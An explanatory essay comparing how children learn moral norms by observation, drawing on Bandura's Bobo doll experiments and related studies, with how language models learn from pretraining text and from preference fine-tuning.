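# Moral learning by observation in childhood and its comparison with the pretraining of language models

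## Two ways to learn a norm, and the argument that one of them is being left out

Children learn many rules by watching other people. A four-year-old sees her older brother slip meat to the dog at dinner, and their father scolds him. The next evening she keeps her food on her plate, and a week later she tells a visiting cousin that people in this house don't feed the dog at the table. She has learned the rule and begun to enforce it without anyone telling it to her or correcting her for breaking it.

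Writers on artificial intelligence often compare training a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) to raising a child. They usually liken parents' praise and correction to the stage of training in which a model gets ratings on its answers. Some writers object that this leaves out most of a childhood. They say that children also learn by watching others, which corresponds to the much longer stage in which a model learns from text that people wrote.

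Psychologists call what the girl did observational learning, a lasting change in what someone knows or does that comes from watching others rather than from the results of the learner's own actions. Her brother got direct feedback, which is approval, correction, reward or punishment for the learner's own conduct. For her, the same scolding was a vicarious punishment. Vicarious rewards and punishments are good or bad consequences that the learner sees happen to someone else. A norm is a rule about what people in a group should or should not do, and people disapprove when someone breaks it. The girl may also have noticed that her family eats at seven, but that is a regularity and not a norm, because nobody disapproves of a guest who is hungry at six.

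Scoldings are only a small part of what children can observe. Children also watch what people do when no reward or punishment follows, overhear adults discussing the neighbours, and listen to stories. Psychologists distinguish acquisition, which is learning an act or rule, from performance, which is carrying it out. The girl may know the rule about the dog and still break it when her father leaves the room. Similarly, a language model may accurately describe what an honest person would do and then give a dishonest answer.

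### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and gives out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of its training. Developers run the model over a large body of documents and keep adjusting its internal numbers so that the tokens which really came next would have received a higher probability. The quantity they push down is the loss. For a document made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ it is

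L = −[ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

that is, minus the sum of the log probability of each token given those before it. Since the probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities, the formula can be shortened, and *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), a paper on measuring and changing the values of language models, writes it as minus the expected log probability of the text.

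Suppose a document contains the sentence "He pushed to the front of the queue and everyone glared." If the model gave "glared" a probability of 0.5, the word adds about 0.7 to the loss (in natural logarithms). If the model gave it 0.01, the word adds 4.6. Training reduces the loss, so the model gets better at predicting glares when somebody jumps a queue, even though no trainer has labelled queue-jumping as wrong or judged anything the model did. The disapproval is in the text and is directed at a character, much as the father's scolding was directed at the brother.

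Midtraining is a shorter stage of document training between pretraining and post-training, usually on a more carefully selected set of texts and with the same loss as pretraining. Usage varies, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the final phase of pretraining.

Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the model into an assistant. One part is supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models write good answers to sample requests and developers train the model to predict them token by token. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but somebody has chosen the answers for their quality.

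Preference fine-tuning is training on judgements of which of two answers is better. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model that gives any answer a score r. Where people preferred answer A to answer B, the loss for that pair is

−log σ( r(A) − r(B) )

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a score two points higher for A gives 0.88, so the loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

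In pretraining, the signal at every token is the word the writer actually put next. In preference fine-tuning, it is a judgment of a whole answer, often one the model itself produced. This difference affects performance. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared imitating examples with training on ranked answers in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, and found that training on rankings performed much better and often improved more with model size.

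Few developers now rely on human raters alone, and current models are mostly rated by software that stands in for people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a midtrained model on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. The rewards came from automatic checks, from rubrics that a judge applied to each task, and from reward models calibrated to human judgements, because no program can simply verify that an answer is helpful or safe.

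### Childhood as a course of feedback

Comparisons of parents to raters are easy to find. *Raising AI*, an essay on a personal blog, has a table that pairs "parents, school, social feedback, praise and correction" with instruction tuning and RLHF. It also pairs evolution and instinct with pretraining, and laws and police with the permissions and monitoring that surround a model in use. The table has no entry for watching other people.

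The blogger Scott Alexander put a more careful version to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, in a conversation published as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. Alexander began with a story he attributed to psychologists, in which a child steals, the parents punish the child, and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". In most people the aversion to stealing is at least partly real, and it later widens into a sense of ethics. Alexander asked why an AI treated similarly would not develop the same way. Yudkowsky replied that inborn structure in human children explains much of this outcome, an objection that applies to nearly every use of the comparison. The child in the story also learns only from the parents' reaction to its own act, with no one else involved.

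People who treat childhood this way often know that feedback can teach the wrong thing. *Alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development*, a forum post, notes that children punished for lying become better liars, which many parents have seen for themselves. The post suggests looking for an AI equivalent of the research on how people come to hold values that nobody directly reinforced. The argument about observation is one response to that suggestion.

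### The argument

Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Children get little direct feedback on moral matters.
2. They acquire norms all the same, largely from observation.
3. Observation resembles learning from text more than it resembles being rated on one's answers.
4. So a comparison that sets childhood beside preference fine-tuning alone leaves out most of the input on both sides.

This argument can't be credited to any one author. Parts of it appear separately in essays on AI training, in psychology, and in online discussions of alignment. When someone in those discussions says that norms are learned through feedback, others regularly reply that small children openly copy the people around them, in moral matters as in others.

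The claim that children get little moral feedback has the least support. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) remark in passing, in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, that children may become decent people without anyone ever telling them the rules that guide their behaviour, but they do not report how often parents correct a child. Everyday experience with two-year-olds suggests that the number may not be small. It is much safer to claim that people hold many norms on which nobody ever corrected them. Most adults who have never stolen from a shop, for example, have also never been punished for stealing from one. This shows that people do not learn norms from direct feedback alone. But the word "most" in the conclusion also requires feedback to be a small share of a child's input, which only measurement can settle.

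There is at least a worked-out account of how children could get their norms largely from observation. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) models a child who builds a broad moral competence from only "sparse noisy observations" of how a few people make moral decisions. The child infers how much weight each person gives to the welfare of others from that person's actions and judgements. It then adjusts its own weights to fit partly with those of the people around it and partly with its own attachments. The model explains how such learning is possible, but it does not establish that real children do most of their learning this way. It also assumes that the child has a fair amount of mental equipment before it observes anyone.

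In everyday life, too, observation and correction can teach a child opposite lessons. Parents who smack a child for hitting punish violence and demonstrate it in the same act. If the child comes away believing that hitting is what bigger people do to smaller ones, the demonstration has had more influence than the punishment. A theory that counts only the punishment would predict that the child learns not to hit.

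Most of the disagreement is about how closely learning from text resembles learning by observation. In both cases, the learner takes in what other people did and what came of it, and nobody is grading the learner's own conduct. But pretraining also corrects the model at every token. This correction concerns what comes next and has nothing to do with approval, and whether a watching child receives any similar constant error signal is a question for psychology. A child also cares what her father thinks of her, which no term in the pretraining loss represents.

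The distinction between observation and feedback also doesn't match the one between pretraining and post-training. Supervised fine-tuning is part of post-training, but the model learns by imitating examples, much like a child whose mother says "watch how I do it." A fair comparison would count preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as direct feedback and place supervised fine-tuning somewhere between observation and feedback.

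*Raising AI* implies a different objection. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, then it has nothing to do with childhood, and parents and raters can stay paired. This division seems to me too neat for the kind of content that documents hold. Evolution may have given the girl a readiness to notice her father's anger, but it did not give her the rule about the dog. Text contains many local rules like that one, along with whatever it shows about human nature in general. Alexander reached a similar view later in the same conversation, concluding that evolution and childhood are separate processes in people, with separate algorithms, while in an AI both happen in one step and by one algorithm. On that description, pretraining corresponds to both, and a table with one row for each will misplace it.

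It is also doubtful whether predicting text teaches values at all. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a common view that pretraining teaches models facts and associations rather than values. The paper questions how clear that division is, since a model could learn a claim such as "powerful AIs are aligned" from its documents. The division also seems less clear for norms than for most subjects. "People glare at queue-jumpers" is a fact, and someone who has learned enough facts like it knows the norm. But knowing a norm (acquisition) is different from acting on it (performance), and the common view may still be right about performance.

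### What follows if the argument holds

Most children grow up with a real aversion to stealing, though their parents correct them only now and then. This is much weaker evidence for the hopeful view that a little feedback is enough to form values if children also spend years watching people pay for things. The corrections may only have shown a child that a rule she already knew applied to her too. A developer who reproduces the corrections without the years of watching has no particular reason to expect the same result.

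By the same accounting, the model also has a large input. In the larger of two setups that Minder and colleagues used, the model trained on 500 billion tokens of documents, while the standard post-training set held 300,000 single-turn conversations. Comparing a child's whole upbringing with only a model's ratings makes the same mistake in the other direction, because it leaves out the documents. If the model can already predict how people respond to deceit, preference fine-tuning need not build a norm against deceit from nothing. It may only have to settle which of many familiar kinds of conduct the assistant should show.

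Whether that is good depends on the documents. A child's parents have some control over whom she watches, while a pretraining corpus includes swindlers' memoirs and forums where people applaud cruelty. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made this point at an event reported by Workday. "Would you teach your child to read the diaries of serial killers?" he asked, and he argued for curating the data so that it models decent behaviour. Hinton takes for granted that training text is like a child's reading, a likeness that the table in *Raising AI* leaves out.

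### Model raising

Aydin and colleagues take the idea furthest as a proposal for developers. In a January 2026 essay in *Communications of the ACM*, they call for a move from "model training" to "model raising", in which the training documents include values from the first token. They argue that a model picks up most of its patterns of reasoning in pretraining, along with a first set of values, "whichever values happen to be implicit" in the raw text. The result is a mixture of personas, which are characters with stable traits and values that a language model can write as. Post-training then steers this mixture towards one acceptable character, but they think it does so too late and too shallowly, and this is how they explain why users can easily talk models out of their rules.

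The essay proposes rewriting the corpus so that a single "I" encounters all of it. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would open with this "I" remarking that it is reading *Moby Dick* today. Facts would be presented through experience, so an encyclopaedia entry on forestry would become a kind grandfather explaining forestry and something about stewardship. Simple material would come before hard material, with definitions of honesty early on and dilemmas in medicine and law much later. Developers would also have to commit to a set of values before training starts. The essay admits that this is difficult, and some customers may not welcome it because they want a neutral base to build on.

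*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) traces the general idea to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to build a "child machine" and educate it. Turing attributed the adult mind to its initial state, education and other experience, and he regarded reward and punishment as only a part of education. Watching a brother get into trouble would presumably count as other experience. The psychologist Alison Gopnik writes in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that caregivers do more than pass on values. They also give children a protected setting in which to try out new values and sometimes reject the old, which neither watching nor correction quite covers.

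Aydin and colleagues complain that a model in pretraining "observes from the outside", and they hold that people develop empathy, trust and reciprocity by taking part in exchanges, not by watching them. If that is true of children, watching does resemble pretraining, as the argument from observation holds, but the resemblance is a reason for worry, because watching would be a poor way to learn the values that matter most. The remedy Aydin and colleagues propose, however, is still a set of documents. The "I" who talks with the grandfather is a character in a script, and the loss is computed the same way on that character's lines as on the grandfather's. A first-person frame might still change what a model learns, but the essay reports no experiment on this. Minder and colleagues, whose team includes several of the essay's authors, have since tested a version of the idea by inserting first-person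 reflections into about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents.

Model raising also still relies on feedback. The corpus is far too large for people to rewrite, so Aydin and colleagues would have an existing model rewrite it in a closed setting where no one is trying to corrupt the model. They hope this teacher will pass on its values along with its knowledge, and that the values will be more deeply embedded in the student than they were in the teacher. The teacher would have acquired those values through ordinary post-training, which includes ratings.

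## Experiments in which children watch a model rewarded or punished

Aydin and colleagues doubt that people can learn the most important values by watching others. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have tested the narrower claim that children learn behavior just by watching someone and take into account what happens to that person. Psychologists call the person being watched "the model", a term unrelated to language models.

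### The Bobo doll

The most famous of these experiments, reported in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961), involved 36 boys and 36 girls from the Stanford University Nursery School, aged from three to just under six. A third watched an adult attack an inflatable doll, a third watched an adult play quietly, and a third watched nobody. The experimenter and a teacher had already rated each child's aggressiveness, and the researchers used these ratings to match the three groups.

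Each child sat at a small table with potato prints and stickers. Across the room an adult had a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot doll called Bobo. Some adults worked quietly on the construction set and ignored the doll. Others began attacking the doll after about a minute. They laid it on its side, sat on it and punched its nose, then stood it up, hit it on the head with the mallet, tossed it in the air and kicked it around the room, shouting phrases such as "Sock him in the nose" and "Pow".

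The odd details were meant to show whether a child was imitating the adult. Many small children will punch an inflatable doll without seeing anyone else do it, but a child who sits on the doll, punches its nose and shouts "Sock him" has almost certainly copied the adult. Nobody had asked the child to watch, and nobody praised or scolded the adult. The child had no chance to try out the acts while watching.

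After ten minutes the experimenter took the child to another part of the school and showed it some attractive toys, including a fire engine and a jet fighter. About two minutes later she took them back, saying that she was saving them for other children. Every child in the study went through this mild provocation. The child then spent twenty minutes in a room that held a tea set, crayons, farm animals, dart guns, a mallet and a smaller Bobo doll. Observers behind a one-way mirror scored each child's behaviour in 240 five-second intervals.

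Of the 24 children who had seen an attack, 22 reproduced some of the adult's distinctive acts. About 70 per cent of the other children scored zero. The table gives the mean number of units in which children copied the physical acts or repeated the aggressive phrases.

| What the child saw | Physical acts, girls | Physical acts, boys | Phrases, girls | Phrases, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman attacking the doll | 5.5 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
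| Man attacking the doll | 7.2 | 25.8 | 2.0 | 12.7 |
| Woman playing quietly | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Man playing quietly | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No adult | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Boys who had watched a man attack the doll spent about a tenth of the session copying him. But children who had seen an attack did about as much plain punching as children who had seen no adult, with both groups averaging between 13 and 14 units. The attack gave children new ways of being rough with the doll, but it is less clear that it made them rougher overall. Children who had seen an attack scored reliably higher on hostile acts the adult had not shown them than children who had seen a quiet adult, but not reliably higher than children who had seen no adult.

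The quiet adults also influenced the children. Girls who had watched a quiet adult used the mallet aggressively in an average of 0.5 units, compared with 13.1 for girls who had watched no one. Children who had watched a quiet adult also spent more than twice as long sitting without touching any toy as children who had watched an attack. The children seem to have learned how lively to be, as well as particular acts.

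Bandura and colleagues recorded some remarks that show the children were also judging what they saw. One child said of the woman who hit the doll, "That's not the way for a lady to behave." A boy who had seen the man called him a good socker and said, "I want to sock like Al." The children brought the norm about ladies with them, since the adults' script contained nothing about how ladies behave. That norm may be one reason boys copied the man's physical attack twice as much as the woman's.

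Bandura, in *Learning through modeling*, describes a follow-up in which some children saw the attack live, some saw it on film, and some saw an adult dressed as a cartoon cat perform it on a television screen. The film taught the distinctive acts as well as the live adult did. The cat taught them less well but weakened children's restraint just as much, so these children were about as aggressive in total. Bandura therefore distinguishes between two effects of a bad example, which can teach a child a new act and can make the child readier to do things it already knew. He also says that people learn equal amounts from demonstrations, pictures and verbal descriptions if these carry the same information and hold attention equally well, and if the learner can follow them. If he is right, a written account can teach a competent reader as much as a demonstration, but this would not hold for most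 four-year-olds.

### A film with three endings

In the 1961 experiment, nothing happened to the adults who attacked the doll. Bandura and the same two colleagues then ran an experiment in which the aggressor was rewarded or punished. According to VioLit, a collection of summaries of research on violence, they divided forty boys and forty girls, with a mean age of 51 months, among two experimental and two control groups. The experimental groups watched a five-minute television programme in which a man's aggression either won him victory over another man or brought him punishment. Children who saw the aggressor win were more aggressive afterwards. Many of them said they would rather be like him than like his victim, even though they called his behaviour mean or wicked. They evidently knew the norm against his behaviour, but they had also seen him succeed by breaking it, and many wanted to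 be like him because he succeeded.

Bandura's 1965 paper *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses* reports the experiment that most clearly separates learning a behavior from performing it. In the experiment, 33 boys and 33 girls watched a film of a man attacking a Bobo doll with unusual acts and phrases. The film had three endings, and 11 boys and 11 girls saw each one.

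In the first ending, another adult came in, called the man a "strong champion" and gave him sweets and soft drinks. In the second, according to Psychology of Learning's *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence*, the other adult called him a "big bully", told him to stop picking on the clown and spanked him with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, no one reacted to the attack.

Each child then spent ten minutes playing freely with a Bobo doll and other toys. Observers counted how many different acts and phrases from the film the child reproduced without prompting. An experimenter then offered the child stickers and fruit juice for each act or phrase the child could show her.

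In free play, children who had seen the man punished copied him least. UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, a university's account of the experiment, reports that children who saw him rewarded and children who saw him face no consequences copied him about equally, and much more than those who saw him punished. But a thesis by Adams (1971), *A test of the "contiguity" and "generalized imitation" theories of social modeling*, reports that the children who saw the reward copied him clearly more than both other groups. The first version fits other accounts of the experiment better. In that version, seeing the man given sweets and praise for his aggression did not make children reliably more likely to copy him than seeing him face no consequences.

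The overall effect came mostly from the girls. Girls who saw the model punished copied much less than girls who saw either of the other endings, while the ending made less difference to boys. It is therefore an overstatement to say that "children" imitate less after seeing punishment, because the result rests largely on three groups of 11 girls.

When the experimenter offered juice and stickers for copying the man, the differences between children who had seen different endings disappeared. Macmillan's psychology textbook reports that almost all the children could reproduce what they had seen. It prints photographs of a girl who had copied nothing while alone with the doll but imitated the man when offered a reward.

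### Acquisition and performance

Bandura concluded that children had learned the attack equally well whichever ending they saw, and that the ending affected only whether they carried it out. This distinction between acquisition and performance went against the leading account of imitation at the time, which Neal Miller and John Dollard had published in 1941. In their theory, a child learns to imitate by trying the act and getting a reward for it. The children at Stanford had neither tried the attack nor been rewarded for it before the test.

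Bandura instead preferred a contiguity theory, in which the child connects things because they occur together. The child sees the man lift the mallet, hears "Sockeroo", sees the doll fall, and stores the sequence in images and words. The child doesn't need a reward to store the sequence, but reward matters later, when the child has some reason to use it. Macmillan's textbook likens the result to Edward Tolman's work on latent learning, in which rats that had explored a maze without food ran it efficiently as soon as food appeared.

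Bandura later divided observational learning into four steps, described in Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning*. A child must pay attention to the act, remember it, be physically able to do it, and want to do it. Seeing the adult rewarded or punished mainly affects the fourth step. A child could therefore fail to follow a household rule for several reasons, only one of which is that the child never learned it.

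The incentive test establishes less than textbooks often infer from it. The groups were too small to show that the children had learned equal amounts. With 22 children watching each ending, a comparison of two groups would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more often than it found one. The adult who offered juice for repeating the attack also gave the children more than a motive, by telling them that hitting this doll was now acceptable. Children would then have reason to stop holding back, whether they had done so because of a norm or out of fear.

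More importantly for the learning of norms, the test measured the children's knowledge of the acts, not of any norm against them. The girl who saw her brother scolded knows how to slip meat under a table, and the scolding taught her that people object to it. Bandura's punished ending gave children the same kind of information, and their restraint in free play suggests that they took it in. We cannot tell from his counts whether they thought "people shouldn't do that" or "someone might spank me". The gap between knowing and doing has a parallel in language models, where later training may suppress conduct without removing what the models learned from documents.

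### Forbidden toys and good deeds

Richard Walters and Ross Parke's *Influence of Response Consequences to a Social Model on Resistance to Deviation* (1964) came closer to ordinary discipline than the work at Stanford, where nobody had forbidden the children to hit the doll. Walters and Parke told young boys not to touch some attractive toys, then showed most of them a film of a child playing with toys he was not supposed to touch. In one version an adult rewarded the child, in another an adult punished him, and in a third nothing happened to him. The rest of the boys saw no film. The experimenters then left each boy alone with the toys.

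Boys who had seen the child in the film rewarded for breaking the rule broke it more readily than boys who had seen him punished. Boys who had seen nothing happen to him behaved much like those who had seen him rewarded. They had just heard an adult forbid the toys, so they learned something new about how serious the rule was when an adult let the child's disobedience pass. The boys who saw the punishment were about as obedient as those who had seen no film. Seeing the punishment seems to have cancelled the effect of the bad example without making the boys more obedient than the prohibition alone had made them.

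In a modern experiment on good deeds, too, seeing an act rewarded had little more effect than seeing it have no consequence. In *Will exposure to different consequences of prosocial behavior always lead to subsequent prosocial behavior*, Li, Mao and Hu (2022) showed short videos to 124 students in Shanghai, whose average age was 18. In one version a person who did something kind was rewarded, in another the kindness brought trouble, and in a third it had no consequence. The students then wrote down how much of their payment for the study they would give in response to a hypothetical charity appeal.

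Seeing the kindness rewarded had no significant effect on how much students offered to charity, compared with seeing no consequence. Students who saw it punished offered less because they felt less moral elevation, the warm, uplifted feeling people get from watching someone behave well. This process differs from fear of being punished, since giving to charity did not put the students at risk of the same misfortune.

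An observed reward may work better when children are already tempted to avoid the conduct because it has a downside for them. Fengling Ma and colleagues tested this in *Promoting Honesty in Young Children Through Observational Learning* (2018). Children played a guessing game in which an adult had asked them not to peek, and many peeked. Those who had watched a classmate admit to peeking and be rewarded for it were more likely to admit it themselves. The children must already have known that they were supposed to tell the truth, but a child who has just cheated has good reason to doubt that admitting it is safe, or even welcome. They could learn that from the classmate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that observation can lead children to act on a norm they already know than that it can teach them a new one.

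Children also resist some of the consequences adults show them. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds* (2012), experimenters used dolls to act out a story in which one doll wronged another and the victim was punished. Some children retold it that way, but more often they changed the ending so that the wrongdoer was punished. By age four, their own sense of who deserved punishment was often strong enough to override an adult's example, though the experiment does not show where that sense came from. If children learned right and wrong by recording who gets punished, we would expect more of them to have retold the story with the victim punished.

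### Observation set against approval

In *Influence of Social Reinforcement and the Behavior of Models in Shaping Children's Moral Judgments* (1963), Bandura and Frederick McDonald compared watching a model with receiving direct feedback, which none of the experiments described so far did. They borrowed a method from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who told children pairs of stories and asked which character was naughtier. In one pair, a boy breaks fifteen cups by accident, and another breaks one cup while trying to steal jam. Younger children tend to condemn the boy who did more damage, which Piaget called an objective judgement. Older children tend to condemn the boy with the worse intention, which he called a subjective judgement.

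Bandura and McDonald identified each child's usual way of judging and then tried to change it to the opposite one. Some children took turns with an adult who consistently gave the opposite kind of answer, and they received approval whenever they answered as the adult did. Others heard the same adult but received no approval for agreeing. A third group heard no adult's answers and received approval whenever they departed from their usual way of judging. Afterwards a different person tested all the children on new stories, with the first adult absent and no approval given for any answer.

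Both groups that had heard the adult changed substantially, while the group that received only approval changed much less. Adding approval to the adult's example gave no clear advantage over the example alone. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that children acquire norms largely from observation, because it directly compared learning from example with learning from approval on a moral question.

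Part of the reason, which Bandura and colleagues had stated two years before, is that rewards can only strengthen a response the learner produces. A child who almost always judges by damage rarely gives an answer about intentions, so the experimenter has almost nothing to approve of. An adult who says aloud that the jam thief is worse supplies the missing answer at once. Praise would presumably do more for a child who wavered between the two kinds of answer, and parents often deal with such children.

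The comparison also tested only a weak form of approval. Hearing a stranger say "very good" during one session is much milder than years of praise and anger from a parent who explains what was wrong. The result supports a claim about mild approval without explanation, but it does not justify conclusions about everything parents do in response to a child's conduct.

Later work with similar stories gave much the same ranking. Hearing an adult's answers was the most effective method, and approval from the experimenter never increased the change. Children who judged by damage moved towards judging by intentions more readily than children who judged by intentions moved the other way. An explanation from the adult helped the children who judged by damage to change, but not those who judged by intentions. If children simply adopted whatever answer they heard, they should have moved equally easily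 in either direction.

Asymmetries of this kind fit the view of Piaget's followers that children come to judge by intentions as their understanding grows. In *Social Learning and Piaget's Theory of Moral Development* (1969), Philip Cowan, Jonas Langer and colleagues repeated the experiment with additional controls and reproduced many of its findings, but disputed that these counted against Piaget. A child who has repeatedly heard an adult call the jam thief naughtier can give that answer without understanding why an intention should matter more than a broken cup. For Piaget, moral development is a change in how children reason, and a change in which culprit they choose is at best indirect evidence of it.

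The film experiment showed a gap between acquisition and performance, because children knew more than their conduct revealed. In Cowan's reading of the stories, the gap may run the other way, with children's answers suggesting more understanding than they have. Distinguishing understanding from repetition requires a test that children would fail if they merely repeated the adult, such as a new kind of story, a request for reasons, or a long delay.

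In *Moral Judgments of Children*, a thesis from McGill University, an experimenter trained the preschoolers who had scored lowest on moral maturity to attend to intentions and ignore irrelevant consequences. The effects lasted for a time and carried over to a new experimenter and new materials. Because this was instruction, it shows that children so young can change how they judge, but not whether overhearing an adult's verdicts would change them as deeply.

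### What adults do and what they preach

The children in Bandura and McDonald's study learned from what an adult said, but adults often act against what they say. In *Preaching and Practicing Generosity* (1970), James Bryan and Nancy Walbek varied an adult's words and actions independently. Schoolchildren watched an adult win prizes in a game and either give some to charity or keep them all. The adult also urged generosity, urged selfishness or talked about something neutral. The children then played the game themselves and had a chance to donate.

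Children who had watched a generous adult gave more. What the adult had preached made little difference to how much they gave, but it had more effect on what they thought of the adult. When the adult urged giving but kept the prizes, the children mostly kept theirs too. This matches the common observation, mentioned earlier in connection with smacking, that a parent's example can outweigh what the parent teaches.

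J. Philippe Rushton used a similar design in *Generosity in Children* (1975) but also retested the children two months later, which studies of this kind usually don't do. The adult's conduct again had a strong immediate effect, while preaching had little. At the retest, children who had seen the generous adult still gave more than children who had seen the selfish one. That is an impressive effect for one afternoon with a stranger at a bowling game, and it is some evidence that children in these studies were not just fitting in with the adult present.

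Sermons may have had little effect in these studies because most seven-year-olds already know that giving to the poor is good. But the children had no way of knowing how much people in this situation actually give until they saw what the adult did. If so, children use whichever source gives them new information. Words could then matter a great deal for norms that children have not yet met, as Bandura and McDonald's results suggest.

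### Whether feedback teaches children to copy

Psychologists who study learning by reward raise a more basic objection. They accept that a child can copy an act no one has rewarded, but ask why children copy at all. Even Bandura and colleagues assumed in 1961 that children imitate because they have been rewarded for it before. A baby who waves back gets smiles, and a toddler who repeats her mother's word for a toy gets the toy. After enough of these rewards, matching what other people do may become rewarding in itself. Learning by observation would then still depend on feedback, but on feedback given earlier and for different acts.

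Adams describes a 1964 experiment by Donald Baer and James Sherman. A puppet nodded, moved its mouth, talked and pressed a bar, and it praised children for copying everything except the bar-pressing. Even so, the children pressed the bar more often, because copying had become a general habit that extended to the unrewarded act.

Adams then tested the idea with a Bobo doll and 36 kindergarten children in Omaha. Half got marbles, trinkets and praise for pressing whichever of three buttons lit the same light the experimenter had lit. The other half played the same game without rewards. All the children then watched a three-minute television recording of a man attacking a Bobo doll. The man was neither rewarded nor punished. Afterward, the children spent eight minutes in a playroom.

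The children who had earned marbles for matching lights attacked the doll significantly more, both by copying the man and in ways of their own. Rewarding one kind of copying had changed how they responded to a quite different example. But when Adams returned and offered rewards for showing what the man had done, the groups no longer differed significantly, so the children who had not earned marbles had also learned what he did. Adams read this as support for both theories, which seems right, since earlier rewards affected children's readiness to copy but were not needed for learning.

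When children's own experience conflicts with what they see happen to others, they may rely on their own experience. In the first experiment in *Vicarious Reinforcement Is a Result of Earlier Learning* (Cigales, 1995), 32 preschoolers copied choices for which they had seen someone else rewarded, though they had not experienced the rewards themselves. In the second, 48 children saw consequences that did not match the ones they had experienced, and they stopped copying the rewarded choices.

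This weakens a version of the argument from observation that treats watching and feedback as separate sources whose contributions can be added together. A small amount of feedback could shape how a child uses everything she sees, by teaching her that copying adults is worthwhile, while observation could still provide most of the content. The girl at the dinner table learned about the dog from her brother's scolding, but she may have understood the scolding because she had been scolded herself.

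### How far to trust the experiments

The most criticized part of Bandura's experiments is the use of a Bobo doll as the victim. The toy is made to be hit and rocks back up afterward, so punching it is rough play, which is not the same as hurting a person. The children may have treated the adult as a guide to the game. Guy Cumberbatch reported in 1990 that children who were new to the Bobo doll were up to five times as likely to copy the attack as children who knew the toy, as one would expect if they were watching the adult to learn what the toy was for.

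The children may also have been doing what they thought the adults wanted. Grant Noble reported in 1975 that a four-year-old arriving for an experiment of this type showed her mother the doll they were supposed to hit. At Stanford the experimenter stayed in the room because many children would not stay alone, and she did paperwork while they swung the mallet. A child could easily take her silence for permission. The fuller designs are less open to this objection. If children had only been trying to please the experimenter, neither the ending of the film nor the behavior of an adult they had met two months before should have made a difference.

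In the 1961 experiment, the man who attacked the doll also scored all 72 children, and for some of them he had been the adult in the room. Psychology of Learning wrongly says the raters did not know which condition each child was in. A second observer scored only half the sessions. Bandura and colleagues report very high agreement between the two, but they also admit that the copied acts revealed which children had seen an attack. Such vivid behaviour is hard to miscount, so bias in the scoring probably did not create the main result.

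The findings about boys and girls are shakier. The overall finding that boys copied more of the physical attack comes from comparing 12 boys with 12 girls, and the comparisons for the man or the woman alone involve six boys and six girls. Boys imitated the man's physical aggression more than girls did, with a t value of 2.07, which the paper reports as significant at the 5 per cent level. With twelve children, that is true only for a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction; a two-sided test gives a probability of between 6 and 7 per cent. The researchers had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible, but it leaves little room for error. They concede that picking out subgroups tends to take advantage of chance differences. All the children also came from one university's nursery school, where few families can have been typical.

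Most of the tests took place within minutes of the demonstration, so they poorly represent how children learn in everyday life. Rushton, however, tested children after two months, and David Hicks found in 1965 that children still reproduced some of a filmed adult's aggression after six months. Both results are evidence against the idea that imitation fades as soon as the child leaves the laboratory, though neither shows whether a child had come to regard the conduct as right.

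Exact modern repetitions of the Bobo doll studies are rare, partly because many psychologists now object to provoking small children and showing them violence. Conclusions in the larger literature on violent media have become more cautious. Psychology of Learning cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Kim, which found that violent media do affect aggression, but less than earlier reviews had claimed, and that a tendency to publish positive results may have inflated the older estimates. Most of this research compares violent with non-violent material, so it provides evidence about whether people copy what they see, but much less about whether it matters that the person on the screen gets caught.

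## Experiments in which children infer a rule from conduct alone

In the 1961 Bobo doll experiment, children copied adults who attacked the doll, even though nobody rewarded or punished those adults. Copying an act doesn't show that a child thinks it is the right thing to do, since a three-year-old may push a block along with a stick just because it looks fun. To find out whether children infer a norm from conduct that nobody rewards, punishes or explains, psychologists have someone else use the same objects differently and see whether the child objects. They usually use a hand puppet for this, because few three-year-olds will tell off a grown-up.

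Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello ran the first experiment of this kind in 2008. They taught two- and three-year-olds simple new games, then had a puppet make a wrong move. The children, especially the three-year-olds, protested or showed the puppet how to play. They let the same move pass when the puppet made it outside the game. But the adults had taught the games with sentences like "This is how daxing goes", so the children had heard there was a right way to play.

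### A puppet who does it differently

In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) showed actions to 64 three-year-olds in German daycare centres without teaching or normative language. In one task, an adult put a wooden block on a polystyrene board and pushed it with a suction head until it fell into a gutter at the end. The child then got the objects and was told only, "Now, you can have that." A puppet called Max, who had been asleep during the demonstration, came back and tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter. Each child did four tasks of this type with different objects.

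For half the children, the adult sat at their table, called them by name and made eye contact. For the other half, the adult was a stranger busy at a separate table who looked at nobody and talked to himself. The act was always the same, but the researchers also varied how familiar the adult seemed with the objects. Some children saw an adult who clearly knew what the objects were for, while others saw one who said "Huh, what's that?" and seemed to make up the act on the spot.

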